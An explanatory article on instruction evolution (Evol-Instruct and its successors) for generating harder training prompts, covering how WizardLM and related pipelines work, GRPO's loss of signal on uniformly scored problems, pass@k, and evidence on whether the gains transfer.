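# Evol-Instruct and evolved training prompts for reasoning models: how they are made and whether the gains transfer

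## What is instruction evolution, and why do reasoning models need harder prompts?

Instruction evolution is a way of making training material for language models. A developer takes an existing task prompt (the seed instruction) and has a language model (the evolver) rewrite it into a harder or less common one, usually over several rounds. The developer then trains a model on the results.

*WizardLM* (2023), the paper that introduced Evol-Instruct, gives a short example. The seed prompt is "Shell scp file" (scp is a command that copies files between computers). In the rewritten version, a user wants to fetch a file from a remote server through port 80, shows the command they typed and the error it produced, and asks how to specify the port. The topic is the same, but there is now a specific mistake to find, a lower-case p where scp requires a capital.

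In 2023, developers used instruction evolution to train chatbots to handle complicated requests. They now use it to write problems for reasoning models, which work at length before they answer. The argument for harder prompts is different for these models, and much of it is simple arithmetic.

### Two ways to use a prompt

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a teacher model writes an answer to the prompt, and a student model learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts the problem several times without an answer to copy, a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The verifier can check mathematics automatically by comparing the final answer with a known one, and code by running tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) credits RLVR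 with substantial gains in both fields.

An easy prompt can still be useful under SFT. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes SFT as giving every training answer the same weight of 1, whether or not the student could already have solved the task. A good answer to an easy question still teaches the student the teacher's format, length and way of explaining. Under RLVR, the model trains only on its own attempts, and if they all succeed there is very little to correct.

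### Where the prompts came from before

People wrote the earliest instruction sets. Researchers added a few hand-written instructions to existing language-processing datasets, and OpenAI hired annotators to write prompts and answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) objected that such collections are expensive and mostly cover tasks already popular in the field.

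Self-Instruct started with a pool of only 175 tasks, written by its authors and their labmates. At each step, they showed GPT-3, an OpenAI model, eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers to go with them. A filter discarded new instructions whose wording overlapped too closely with existing ones, and the rest were added to the pool, which grew to 52,445 instructions. One author checked a sample of 200 and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT.

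*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 seeds but used a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which wrote 52,000 prompts with answers for under 500 dollars. The Stanford group then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on them. Five student authors compared the result blind with text-davinci-003 and preferred Alpaca 90 times to 89. The test was small, and the group called it preliminary, but it showed how cheaply a laboratory could imitate a commercial model on everyday requests.

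Neither recipe favours difficult instructions. The overlap filter selects instructions that differ from their neighbours, but these can still be trivial. Self-Instruct's instructions average 16 words and its answers 19. *WizardLM* criticised this lack of difficulty and extended the criticism to prompts written by people: few annotators are experts, hard prompts take effort to invent, and annotators get tired. As evidence, ChatGPT rated the difficulty of prompts from 1 to 10, and scored most of them as easy in both the Alpaca set and a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. But ChatGPT was also the model used to evolve prompts, so it was not an independent judge, and prompts from ordinary users are weak evidence of what tired annotators write. Still, both model-generated and human-written prompts probably are mostly easy.

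### Why a solved problem gives no signal

The common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO saves that expense by comparing attempts with one another. It samples a group of attempts at one problem, gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and computes

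$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This number is the attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose six of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the rewards provide no direction for changing the model.

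Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the effect exactly. With $k$ right answers among $G$ attempts, the update on that problem is the contrast between right and wrong attempts multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For eight attempts the multiplier is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when seven are right, and zero when all are. If the model's pass rate on the problem, the share of its attempts that succeed, is $p$, then the chance of drawing a group with no signal is

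$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a pass rate of 0.95, all eight attempts are correct about 66% of the time. At 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups are all correct or all wrong. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 5% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 95% of the time.

| Pass rate | No-signal groups, 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically none |
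| 0.80 | 17% | 2.8% | practically none |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups help, but going from 8 attempts to 64 takes eight times the compute, and at a pass rate of 0.99 half the groups are still uniform. A moderate average pass rate doesn't prevent the problem either. If the model solves half the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the average is 0.5, but 92% of groups of eight are uniform and carry no signal. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that variation in pass rates across problems can only raise the share of uniform groups above what the average implies. It also reports that 69% of 800 logged groups from a real run, with four attempts each, were uniform.

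### How much of a problem set is usable

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that comes with pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. At eight attempts per problem, 44% of the problems would yield no signal. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, eight times on each of about 78,000 problems pooled from widely used open sets. Roughly 88% of the problems gave no signal because the eight answers were all right or all wrong. The model failed every time on only 6.3% of the problems, so more than four fifths of the pool was too easy for it. A stronger model would be expected to give a higher share of problems with no signal, but the two collections also differ, so the gap between 44% and 88% can't be attributed to model strength alone.

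Training itself reduces the supply of useful problems. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained a 32-billion-parameter model and found that the share of problems it solved on every attempt kept rising during the run. They responded with dynamic sampling, which draws extra problems and drops those whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. Adding this step to an already improved recipe raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Dynamic sampling discards some of the attempts the model generates, and it still needs a stock of usable problems.

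GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same score, because it compares attempts only with each other. Comparing them with a fixed baseline avoids this. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* tests such a fix on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With four attempts per problem, it reached 73.8%, against 28.4% for a standard GRPO variant. With eight attempts, the gap shrank to 85.8% against 81.7%. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) instead trains on problems that the model solves eight times out of eight, and includes two constructed wrong attempts in each group to provide a contrast. These methods recover signal that GRPO discards, but no algorithm can give a model much room to improve on a problem it almost always solves. In the simplest mathematical model of a single problem, the slope of the success rate is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of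 0.5 and under 0.05 at 0.95.

So the useful prompts are harder than those in most collections, but how hard a prompt is depends on the model. When Lu and colleagues took problems that a weaker model did not always solve and switched the target model, about a third of the problems moved between never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Many problems also counted as never solved only because the limit on answer length was too low. Raising it from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (fragments of words) cut the never-solved share for gpt-oss-120b from 33.1% to 10.6%.

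Training problems can also be too hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) split training problems by how often two small mathematics models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) solved them in eight attempts. Medium problems produced the largest gains and hard ones the smallest, and training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set. Training on one hard problem at a time improved the model in some runs but damaged it in many. The rare rewarded attempt was sometimes a lucky guess. On one geometry problem, the model wrote the right number with no reasoning, and the verifier rewarded it because it checks only the final answer. A larger model would find a different set of problems too hard, but this kind of verifier can reward lucky guesses from a model of any size.

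Selecting medium-difficulty problems from an existing collection takes little effort and helps somewhat. Lu and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b on the whole 78,000-problem pool raised its average over eight mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 points, while the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8. Newly written problems, built from hard seeds and kept only when the model solved them some of the time, raised it by 8.6. How the problems were written also mattered. In a controlled comparison, training on variations produced by directly asking a strong model to vary the seeds did slightly worse (63.9) than training on the seeds themselves (65.3), because many of the variations were shallow. In a comparison on competition mathematics with equal data budgets, *Question Begets Question* (2026) found that training on a fixed set reached a plateau, while repeatedly generating variants suited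 to the model's current ability kept improving it. In some recent systems, the model being trained also writes the problems.

### Pass@k: solving more problems, or solving them more often

A higher pass rate can come about in two ways. The model may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then, or it may solve problems that were out of its reach. The usual instrument for telling these apart is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem with pass rate $p$ it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, evaluators draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and use the estimator that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early code-writing model:

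$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers in eight attempts, for example, pass@4 comes to 79%.

The choice of $k$, the number of attempts per problem, can reverse a ranking of models. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt, the first model scores 53% and the second 13%. With a hundred attempts, the first reaches about 70%, because it will probably still fail the first problem, and the second reaches close to 100%.

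In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many attempts but left pass@k unchanged, which suggested that the model had become more consistent without solving new problems. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that this was partly because they had reused prompts from the earlier SFT stage. This was an early result on a 7-billion-parameter model, and it does not settle what better prompts can do.

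### Three distances of transfer

Whether the benefit of harder prompts carries over to other tasks depends on how similar those tasks are to the training problems. For a model trained on school mathematics, the most similar tasks are harder problems of the same kind, such as competition mathematics. Other technical subjects, such as physics or programming, are less similar. Tasks that are not reasoning problems, such as writing a letter or following a request to answer in exactly three paragraphs, are the least similar.

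Papers often use the label "out-of-domain" for both near and distant transfer. *DeepSeekMath* applies reinforcement learning to English questions from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, and counts every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including two sets of mathematics problems in Chinese. The model gained 6.4 and 4.2 points on the Chinese sets. These gains show transfer to another language within mathematics, but they are no evidence of transfer to programming or letter-writing. The test plan in *Save Your Saturated Data* comes closer to separating near transfer from distant transfer. Training uses only MATH problems, and the eight benchmarks cover mathematics (including recent AIME exams), general reasoning (including graduate-level science questions) and instruction following, so the results would show if a gain was confined to mathematics.

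## How does the original Evol-Instruct pipeline work?

In the original Evol-Instruct pipeline, a team from Microsoft and Peking University had ChatGPT (the commercial model gpt-3.5-turbo) rewrite each of the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca set and answer the result. They removed the failures and repeated the process for four rounds. They started from Alpaca so that the final training set would contain almost no human-written instructions. The version of *WizardLM* published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, includes the prompts they gave ChatGPT, which contain most of the method.

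### Six ways to rewrite a prompt

For each instruction in each round, the pipeline picks one of six operations at random. Five of them, the "in-depth" operations, make the instruction harder. The sixth, the "in-breadth" operation, replaces it with a new one.

| Operation | ChatGPT's task |
|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add one more requirement |
| Deepen | Widen and deepen what the prompt asks about an issue |
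| Concretize | Swap general concepts for specific ones |
| Increase reasoning steps | If a little thought would solve the task, explicitly ask for several steps of reasoning |
| Complicate input | Add material in a set format, such as XML, a database table, Python code or a shell command |
| In-breadth | Invent a rarer prompt in the same domain, about as long and as hard |

The in-depth prompts all open by telling ChatGPT to make the given prompt "a bit harder" for famous AI systems, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, while ensuring that people can still understand and respond to it. Four of the five prompts also allow ChatGPT to add only 10 to 20 words, so four such rewrites in a row add at most 80 words. The team kept the steps small because, according to *WizardLM*, a training set full of extremely complex instructions would harm the trained model's ability to generalise. That is plausible, but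 the team reported no comparison between "a bit harder" and a bolder wording.

The prompt for complicating the input has no word limit. A limit would hardly work, since one of the prompt's worked examples turns a single line about PHP code that fetches XML data into a long question with an XML file, a script and a bug. This is the only operation that comes with worked examples. The question about copying a file through port 80 is also one of them, so it shows what the team wanted from ChatGPT, not what ChatGPT produced.

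### What happens to "1+1=?"

*WizardLM* illustrates the operations with the seed "1+1=?". Concretizing turns it into a question about fruit: someone has an apple, receives a banana, and wants to know how many fruits that makes. Deepening turns it into the question of when 1+1 does not equal 2. The in-breadth operation leaves arithmetic altogether and asks for the speed of light in a vacuum. (The prompt calls for the same domain, so ChatGPT evidently had some freedom here.)

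The next round starts from the new question. Deepening the speed-of-light question produces a question about how physicists measure and define that speed. Complicating the input produces a table to fill in, with rows for air, water and glass. Increasing the reasoning steps produces the question of how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum.

That last question has no answer, because sound does not travel through a vacuum. Other examples in the same illustration are also flawed. One is a request to prove that 1+1=2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture", which is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes. Another is a request for the value of a formula in Python code that picks a random whole number from 1 to 10, so there is no single right answer. The formula also uses `^` for squaring, which means something else in Python, and the line would crash. These few examples can't show how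 common such defects were in the real data, but they show what kind to expect when prompts are evolved only to be harder and still sound reasonable.

### The answers, and four rules for discarding failures

ChatGPT both rewrites the instructions and writes the training answers. The pipeline sends it each rewritten instruction with no added text and stores the reply. This is awkward because the in-depth prompts are meant to produce tasks that are harder for ChatGPT, and the student model is then trained to reproduce ChatGPT's attempts at those tasks.

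A filter discards a rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT, shown the old and new instructions, judges them equal in their requirements and in the depth and breadth of the question.
- The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which the team took as a sign that ChatGPT was struggling.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new instruction contains scraps of the evolving prompt, such as "given prompt" or "rewritten prompt".

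When a rewrite fails, the old instruction goes back into the pool unchanged and gets another chance in the next round.

These checks take little compute and remove obviously broken output, but they don't test whether a question has a correct answer or whether the answer given is correct. If ChatGPT had confidently calculated how much faster light is than sound in a vacuum, the question and answer would have gone into the training set. The "sorry" rule also removes short refusals, which affects what the student learns about declining a request.

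### The arithmetic

By its own count, the team made 624,000 calls to ChatGPT (52,000 instructions × 4 rounds × 3 calls). *WizardLM* does not list the three calls, but they could have been one to rewrite the instruction, one to answer it and one to check whether the instruction had changed. Four rounds produce up to 208,000 rewrites, or 260,000 instructions with the seeds. The final pool had about 250,000. If that figure includes the seeds, the filter rejected only about 5% of the rewrites.

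Each operation has the same chance of selection, so an instruction meets the in-breadth operation with probability 1/6 in each round. The chance that a chain of four rewrites never meets it is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^4 \approx 0.48$$

So, ignoring failed rewrites, roughly half of the chains stay on their seed's subject and only make the prompt harder, and the rest change subject at least once. The real proportion may have been different. A copy of the team's script, which the GitHub user FoobarProtocol (2023) posted after the team had removed the original, loads the in-breadth prompt but only four in-depth prompts, leaving out the one that complicates the input. With five equally likely operations, a chain would have a 41% chance of never changing subject. However, the script could have been a simplified release, since it also lacks a filter.

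For the main experiment, the team randomly sampled 70,000 instructions from the pool, to match the amount of data used to train Vicuna, a rival chatbot. The pool contained the seeds and the output of all four rounds, so about a fifth of the sample would have been unevolved Alpaca instructions. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on the sample took 140 hours on eight GPUs.

### Did the prompts get harder?

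The ICLR version of *WizardLM* tests this with three kinds of judge. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five people rated the difficulty of 600 instructions, and the averages on a ten-point scale were as follows:

| Judge | Alpaca seeds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Prompts from ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.00 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 | 4.31 |
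| People | 3.15 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 | 4.55 |

The human ratings largely address the concern that ChatGPT was grading its own work. In a further check on 300 pairs of instructions, ChatGPT agreed with the majority of the human judges about which instruction was harder nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other (kappa 0.66 against 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Difficulty rose much less gradually than the wording of the prompts suggests. By the human ratings, the first round added 2.4 points, and the next three together added 1.3. After one round, the evolved Alpaca seeds were already rated harder than the prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT. However, a prompt with a long list of requirements can look demanding and still be easy for a model to satisfy, and the team did not measure how often any model failed the evolved prompts.

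The evidence that evolved instructions are more varied is weaker. The team converted the instructions to numerical vectors, projected them onto a plane and sorted them into 20 clusters. The evolved instructions looked more spread out than the Alpaca or user-written ones, but the team describes this analysis as qualitative.

### The 2023 evaluation

*WizardLM* first appeared on 24 April 2023 and was revised in June 2023 and May 2025. The ICLR version uses different models and reports different figures from the earlier version, and the two are easy to confuse. Microsoft's page for *WizardLM*, for example, lists the ICLR paper but carries an earlier abstract. All the models in both versions, including the ChatGPT of the time, have long been superseded, but the results matter here because they led other developers to evolve prompts.

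In the 2023 version, the team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the 70,000 sampled instructions and called the result WizardLM. They compared it with Alpaca, ChatGPT and Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. For the test, the team collected 218 real prompts covering 29 skills from sites such as GitHub, Reddit and Twitter. Ten annotators ranked the answers on relevance, knowledge, reasoning, calculation and accuracy, without knowing which model had produced them. WizardLM did significantly better than Alpaca and Vicuna.

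Annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers on 40.8% of the prompts and WizardLM's on 28.0%, with ties on the rest. On the hardest prompts, those with a difficulty of 8 or more, they preferred WizardLM's answers, by 42.9% to 35.0%. The abstract of *WizardLM* highlighted the win on hard prompts, but the release notes described the model as behind ChatGPT on the whole test set and still in a "baby state".

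The win over ChatGPT on hard prompts is weak evidence because the hard section was only part of the 218 prompts. If it had contained 100 prompts, each counted once as a win, a loss or a tie, the standard error of the difference would be almost 9 points, more than the 7.9-point lead. Pooling votes from several annotators would reduce the noise somewhat, but it would not add any prompts. The ICLR abstract no longer mentions the win.

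The same team designed the method, chose the test prompts and ran the comparison, but the prompts came from real users. Prompts generated by the evolver would have given WizardLM a more obvious advantage.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

A model trained on ChatGPT's answers will pick up ChatGPT's style, and annotators may reward that style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a month after WizardLM's release, though not on WizardLM itself. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on conversations and answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, academic questions and coding, the same models did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse. In one example, a trained model explained a machine-learning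 algorithm in ChatGPT's format, with a confident overview and a tidy list of differences, but the content was completely wrong.

Imitation did work for the kind of task that the training data covered well. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual benchmark, its score on that benchmark rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's.

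Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how people and GPT-4 judge answers. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, some with deliberate flaws, then collected pairwise preferences and converted them into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Crowd workers gave correct answers of about 100 words a rating of 1091. Answers of the same length with several major factual errors got 1025, while correct answers of about 50 words got only 970. GPT-4 as a judge penalized major errors much more, but it still rated longer answers with several minor errors (1206) above short correct ones (1096). Expert annotators, all with at least a master's degree, ranked short correct answers above long ones with major errors.

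WizardLM's annotators were "well-educated", and accuracy was one of their criteria, so they may have been closer to these experts than to crowd workers. But many of the test prompts required code, mathematics or specialist knowledge, where wrong answers take time to spot. The human ranking is therefore better evidence of how good the answers looked than of how often they were right.

### What the ICLR version adds

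Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid this problem, and the ICLR version of *WizardLM* includes several. It also uses LLaMA 13B instead of 7B and a much better baseline. To build the baseline, the team extended the Alpaca dataset to 70,000 instructions with Self-Instruct, replaced the old answers with ChatGPT's, and retrained Alpaca on the result. Alpaca and WizardLM then had the same base model, teacher and number of instructions.

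| Benchmark | Alpaca | Vicuna | Tulu | WizardLM | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.4 | 24.3 | 36.5 | 37.2 | 80.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.2 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 48.1 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 46.6 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 41.6 | 52.7 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 47.0 |
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | 33.3 | 70.4 | 45.3 | 75.3 | 89.4 |
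| The 218 test prompts (GPT-4 as judge) | 76.6 | 86.9 | 79.8 | 89.1 | 100 |

The gap between Alpaca and WizardLM is the paper's best evidence that evolving the prompts helped. WizardLM scored more than four times as high as Alpaca on GSM8K, which a better imitation of ChatGPT's tone would not explain. The evolved prompts differed from Alpaca's in length and subject as well as difficulty, so it is less clear which property was responsible. The comparison also omits the base LLaMA 13B model, so the figures do not show how much of each score predates fine-tuning.

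WizardLM's lead over other models is smaller. Vicuna beat it on TruthfulQA. Tulu, another LLaMA 13B model from the same period, matched WizardLM on MMLU and came within a point of it on GSM8K. Some of these differences are no larger than the noise within a single training run. WizardLM's MMLU score went from 52.5 to 50.6 to 52.9 across three checkpoints in the last half-epoch. Its leads over Vicuna of about 13 points on GSM8K and 11 on HumanEval are too large to be this kind of noise.

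The last row of the table illustrates the problem with judging models by preference. GPT-4 gave WizardLM 89% of ChatGPT's score on the team's test prompts, but WizardLM solved fewer than half as many school mathematics problems as ChatGPT. A variant that started from ChatGPT users' prompts instead of Alpaca reached 99% of ChatGPT's score with GPT-4 as the judge, but its GSM8K result was lower than WizardLM's, at 31.5.

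The team traced that fall to the seeds. ChatGPT classified 11.8% of a sample of Alpaca instructions as mathematics, but only 4.3% of a sample of the user prompts. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitation improved the student in the areas its training data covered. Evolution made the seeds harder, but the mix of seeds still strongly influenced what the student learned. The user prompts were nevertheless the better seeds overall, averaging 61.9 across all nine benchmarks against 59.0 for the Alpaca instructions.

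Other substitutions give a sense of proportion:

- With Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model, in place of ChatGPT as the evolver, the average fell from 59.0 to 56.3. The method does not depend on ChatGPT, though it did work better with it.
- Training on all 250,000 instructions instead of 70,000 raised the average to 60.3, and GSM8K by only 0.3 points.
- Changing the base model from LLaMA 13B to the newer and smaller Mistral 7B raised the average to 65.8, and GSM8K from 37.2 to 59.5.

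Using a better base model raised scores far more than using three and a half times as much evolved data, which agrees with the main conclusion of Gudibande and colleagues. Evolution still made a large difference on the better base model, Mistral 7B, which scored only 32.1 on GSM8K when the team trained it on the Alpaca data.

The team varied the seeds, the evolver, the amount of data and the base model, but reported no run with one of the six operations removed. They wrote the operations by hand for general chat requests, and their results do not show which operations a developer should keep for another kind of task.

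## How are the rules of evolution chosen and automated?

The six operations in *WizardLM* suit general chat requests, but some of them work badly elsewhere. Extra conditions usually make a letter harder to write, but they can leave a mathematics problem no harder than before. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* when they had a model make school mathematics problems more complex without telling it how. One problem asked how many crackers Nedy ate in a week. The rewritten version added that Nedy eats them only after 5 pm, blindfolded, standing on one foot and reciting the alphabet backward, none of which changes the calculation. Other rules make sense in only one subject. For example, a limit on running time can make a programming task harder, but it is meaningless in a chat.

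### Hand-written rules for code and mathematics

The first solution was to write new rules for each subject. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, replaced the *WizardLM* prompts with a short request to make a programming question a bit harder, followed by one of five methods:

- Add new constraints, in about ten words.
- Replace a common requirement with a rarer and more specific one.
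- Add reasoning steps, if a few logical steps would solve the problem.
- Supply a piece of wrong code as a misleading reference.
- Set stricter limits on time or memory, "but please refrain from doing so frequently".

Only the rules about wrong code and efficiency limits are really new. The team used gpt-3.5-turbo to evolve the roughly 20,000 programming instructions in Code Alpaca and to write the answers. After each round, the team trained a model on all the data so far and tested it on separate problems, planning to stop when the score fell. The score peaked after three rounds, which produced about 78,000 examples, including the original instructions.

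Luo and colleagues also trained on each round separately, with 19,000 to 20,000 examples per round. Training on the seeds gave a HumanEval score of 45.7%, the first evolved round gave 56.1%, and the three later rounds gave between 51.2% and 54.3%. Rewriting the seeds once clearly helped. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the scores of the evolved rounds differ by at most eight problems. The later rounds were no better than the first on their own, though mixing several rounds gave the best results. Every evolved round used all five methods together, so these results don't show whether the wrong code or the efficiency limits contributed anything.

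*WizardMath* (2023) uses GPT-4 to make math problems easier as well as harder. In two downward rounds, GPT-4 simplifies a problem or writes an easier one on another topic. In three upward rounds, it adds constraints, makes the problem more concrete or increases the reasoning required. The seed problems came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and the student model in the following comparison was Mistral 7B.

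| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 59.7 | 15.1 |
| Plus two downward rounds | 74.5 | 34.7 |
| Plus two upward rounds | 77.1 | 38.6 |
| Plus three upward rounds | 78.6 | 42.5 |
| Plus all five rounds | 81.2 | 46.2 |

Two rounds of easier problems produced about five sixths as much gain as two rounds of harder ones, so much of the gain probably has little to do with difficulty. It may come from the examples that each round adds, or from the step-by-step answers that GPT-4 wrote for the evolved problems, since people wrote the answers to the originals. The harder problems still led to scores 2.6 points higher than the easier ones on GSM8K and 3.9 points higher on MATH.

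*WizardMath* also includes a safeguard against rewrites that go wrong. GPT-4 ranked evolved problems by how difficult and how clearly defined they were, and the team trained a reward model to predict these rankings. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the reward for an answer was

$$r = r^q \cdot r^a$$

where $r^q$ is the reward model's score for the problem and $r^a$ is a second reward model's score for the weakest step in the answer. All attempts at one problem share the same $r^q$, so this factor doesn't help the student tell a good attempt from a bad one. It makes clear, hard problems count for more. Adding it raised Mistral 7B from 87.2 to 90.7 on GSM8K and from 52.7 to 55.4 on MATH. The team used PPO. Under GRPO the factor would cancel out, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each problem's rewards.

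### Letting a model choose the rules

Writing rules for every new subject takes time and expertise. Zeng and colleagues, at Microsoft, handed the job to the evolver. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, starts with a single prompt for all subjects, which takes the evolver through four steps:

1. List every way to make the instruction a bit harder for assistants such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, apart from changing its language.
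2. Plan a rewrite that combines several of these ways.
3. Carry out the plan, adding only 10 to 20 words.
4. Review the result and correct anything unreasonable.

The evolver can then propose a memory limit for a program, or another unknown for an equation, without a person having written either rule. A second model, the optimizer (GPT-4), improves this starting prompt in a loop, using a sample of about 2,000 seeds:

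1. The evolver rewrites ten instructions with the current prompt.
2. The optimizer reads the rewrites and lists what went wrong, for example that an instruction did not become more complex.
3. The optimizer revises the prompt to prevent these faults. It does the analysis and revision five times in parallel, which gives five candidate prompts.
4. The evolver tries each candidate on 50 other instructions and answers the results. The candidate with the fewest failures becomes the current prompt.

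The loop stops when the failure rate no longer falls, or after a set number of steps (ten by default). The evolver then rewrites the whole dataset with the final prompt. For a candidate prompt, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r} F(r)$$

where $D$ is the set of 50 test instructions and $F(r)$ is 1 if the reply $r$ to a rewritten instruction shows a sign of failure. There are three such signs. A reply that starts with "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark suggests that the rewrite is no longer a task. One that starts with "Sure" and ends with a question mark suggests that the task is too vague. The phrase "please provide" suggests that the rewrite has lost information.

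These signs show only whether the rewrite still works as a request, not how difficult it is, so any push towards harder prompts has to come from the optimizer's comments. Like the filter in *WizardLM*, they also miss nonsensical problems that the model answers anyway.

The optimizer's revisions for GSM8K were sensible. The first added instructions to identify the variables, constants, operations and conditions in a problem, and to include more of them or make them depend on each other. The second added a warning against irrelevant concepts. By step 12, the prompt also included a consistency check and a test that the new problem was solvable and harder. The student's scores improved up to that point and then dropped quickly, perhaps because the prompt had accumulated unnecessary text.

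Whether the evolver followed these rules is less clear. In one of the paper's examples, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The starting prompt produced the same sum in pompous language, with "individuals categorized as friends". After one revision the wording was better, but the sum was still 48 + 24. In another example, some pills cost 1.50 each and the others cost 5.50 more. The final rewrite gives the second price as 7.00, which saves the solver a step.

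Even so, student models trained on the data performed better. The main comparison used the same evolver for both methods, one round of evolution and equal amounts of data. Each cell gives the smaller student's score, then the larger one's.

| Benchmark | Seeds | Hand-written rules | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.88 / 7.65 | 6.80 / 7.76 | 7.51 / 8.09 |
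| AlpacaEval | 84.1 / 88.0 | 86.7 / 89.5 | 84.4 / 91.4 |
| GSM8K | 56.9 / 70.6 | 63.2 / 79.2 | 70.7 / 82.5 |
| HumanEval | 57.9 / 72.0 | 61.6 / 73.2 | 65.9 / 77.4 |

The hand-written rules beat the automated ones only on AlpacaEval with the smaller student model. Finding a better prompt took 6,120 extra model calls, which is a small number compared with the calls needed to build a large dataset.

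The advantage depended heavily on which model rewrote the problems. With GPT-4, the smaller student scored 70.7 on GSM8K with the optimized rules and 63.2 with the hand-written ones. With GPT-3.5, the scores were 64.4 and 61.4. The starting prompt reached 62.7 with GPT-3.5 without optimization, so optimization added 1.7 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. Optimization helped more when the starting prompt was deliberately crude, raising the score from 59.4 to 62.7.

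### Tags taken from other prompts

With a fixed prompt, even an optimized one, the evolver can keep reusing the same ideas. *Tag-Evol* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) supplies it with ideas from a pool of tags collected from all the seeds. To create the tags, a model first names a few general aspects of each seed task, such as the skill required, and then gives specific tags for each aspect, such as "conditions on variables".

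The evolver receives a seed instruction, a random batch of tags and a budget $b$. It chooses $b$ tags that suit the seed and are not already part of it, plans how to work them in, rewrites the instruction with between 10 and $20b$ extra words, and checks the result. Earlier methods evolve an instruction in repeated rounds, so a mistake in the first round carries over into the second and third. Tag-Evol instead varies the budget to produce three versions directly from each seed, with 1, 3 and 5 tags for mathematics and 3, 5 and 7 for code.

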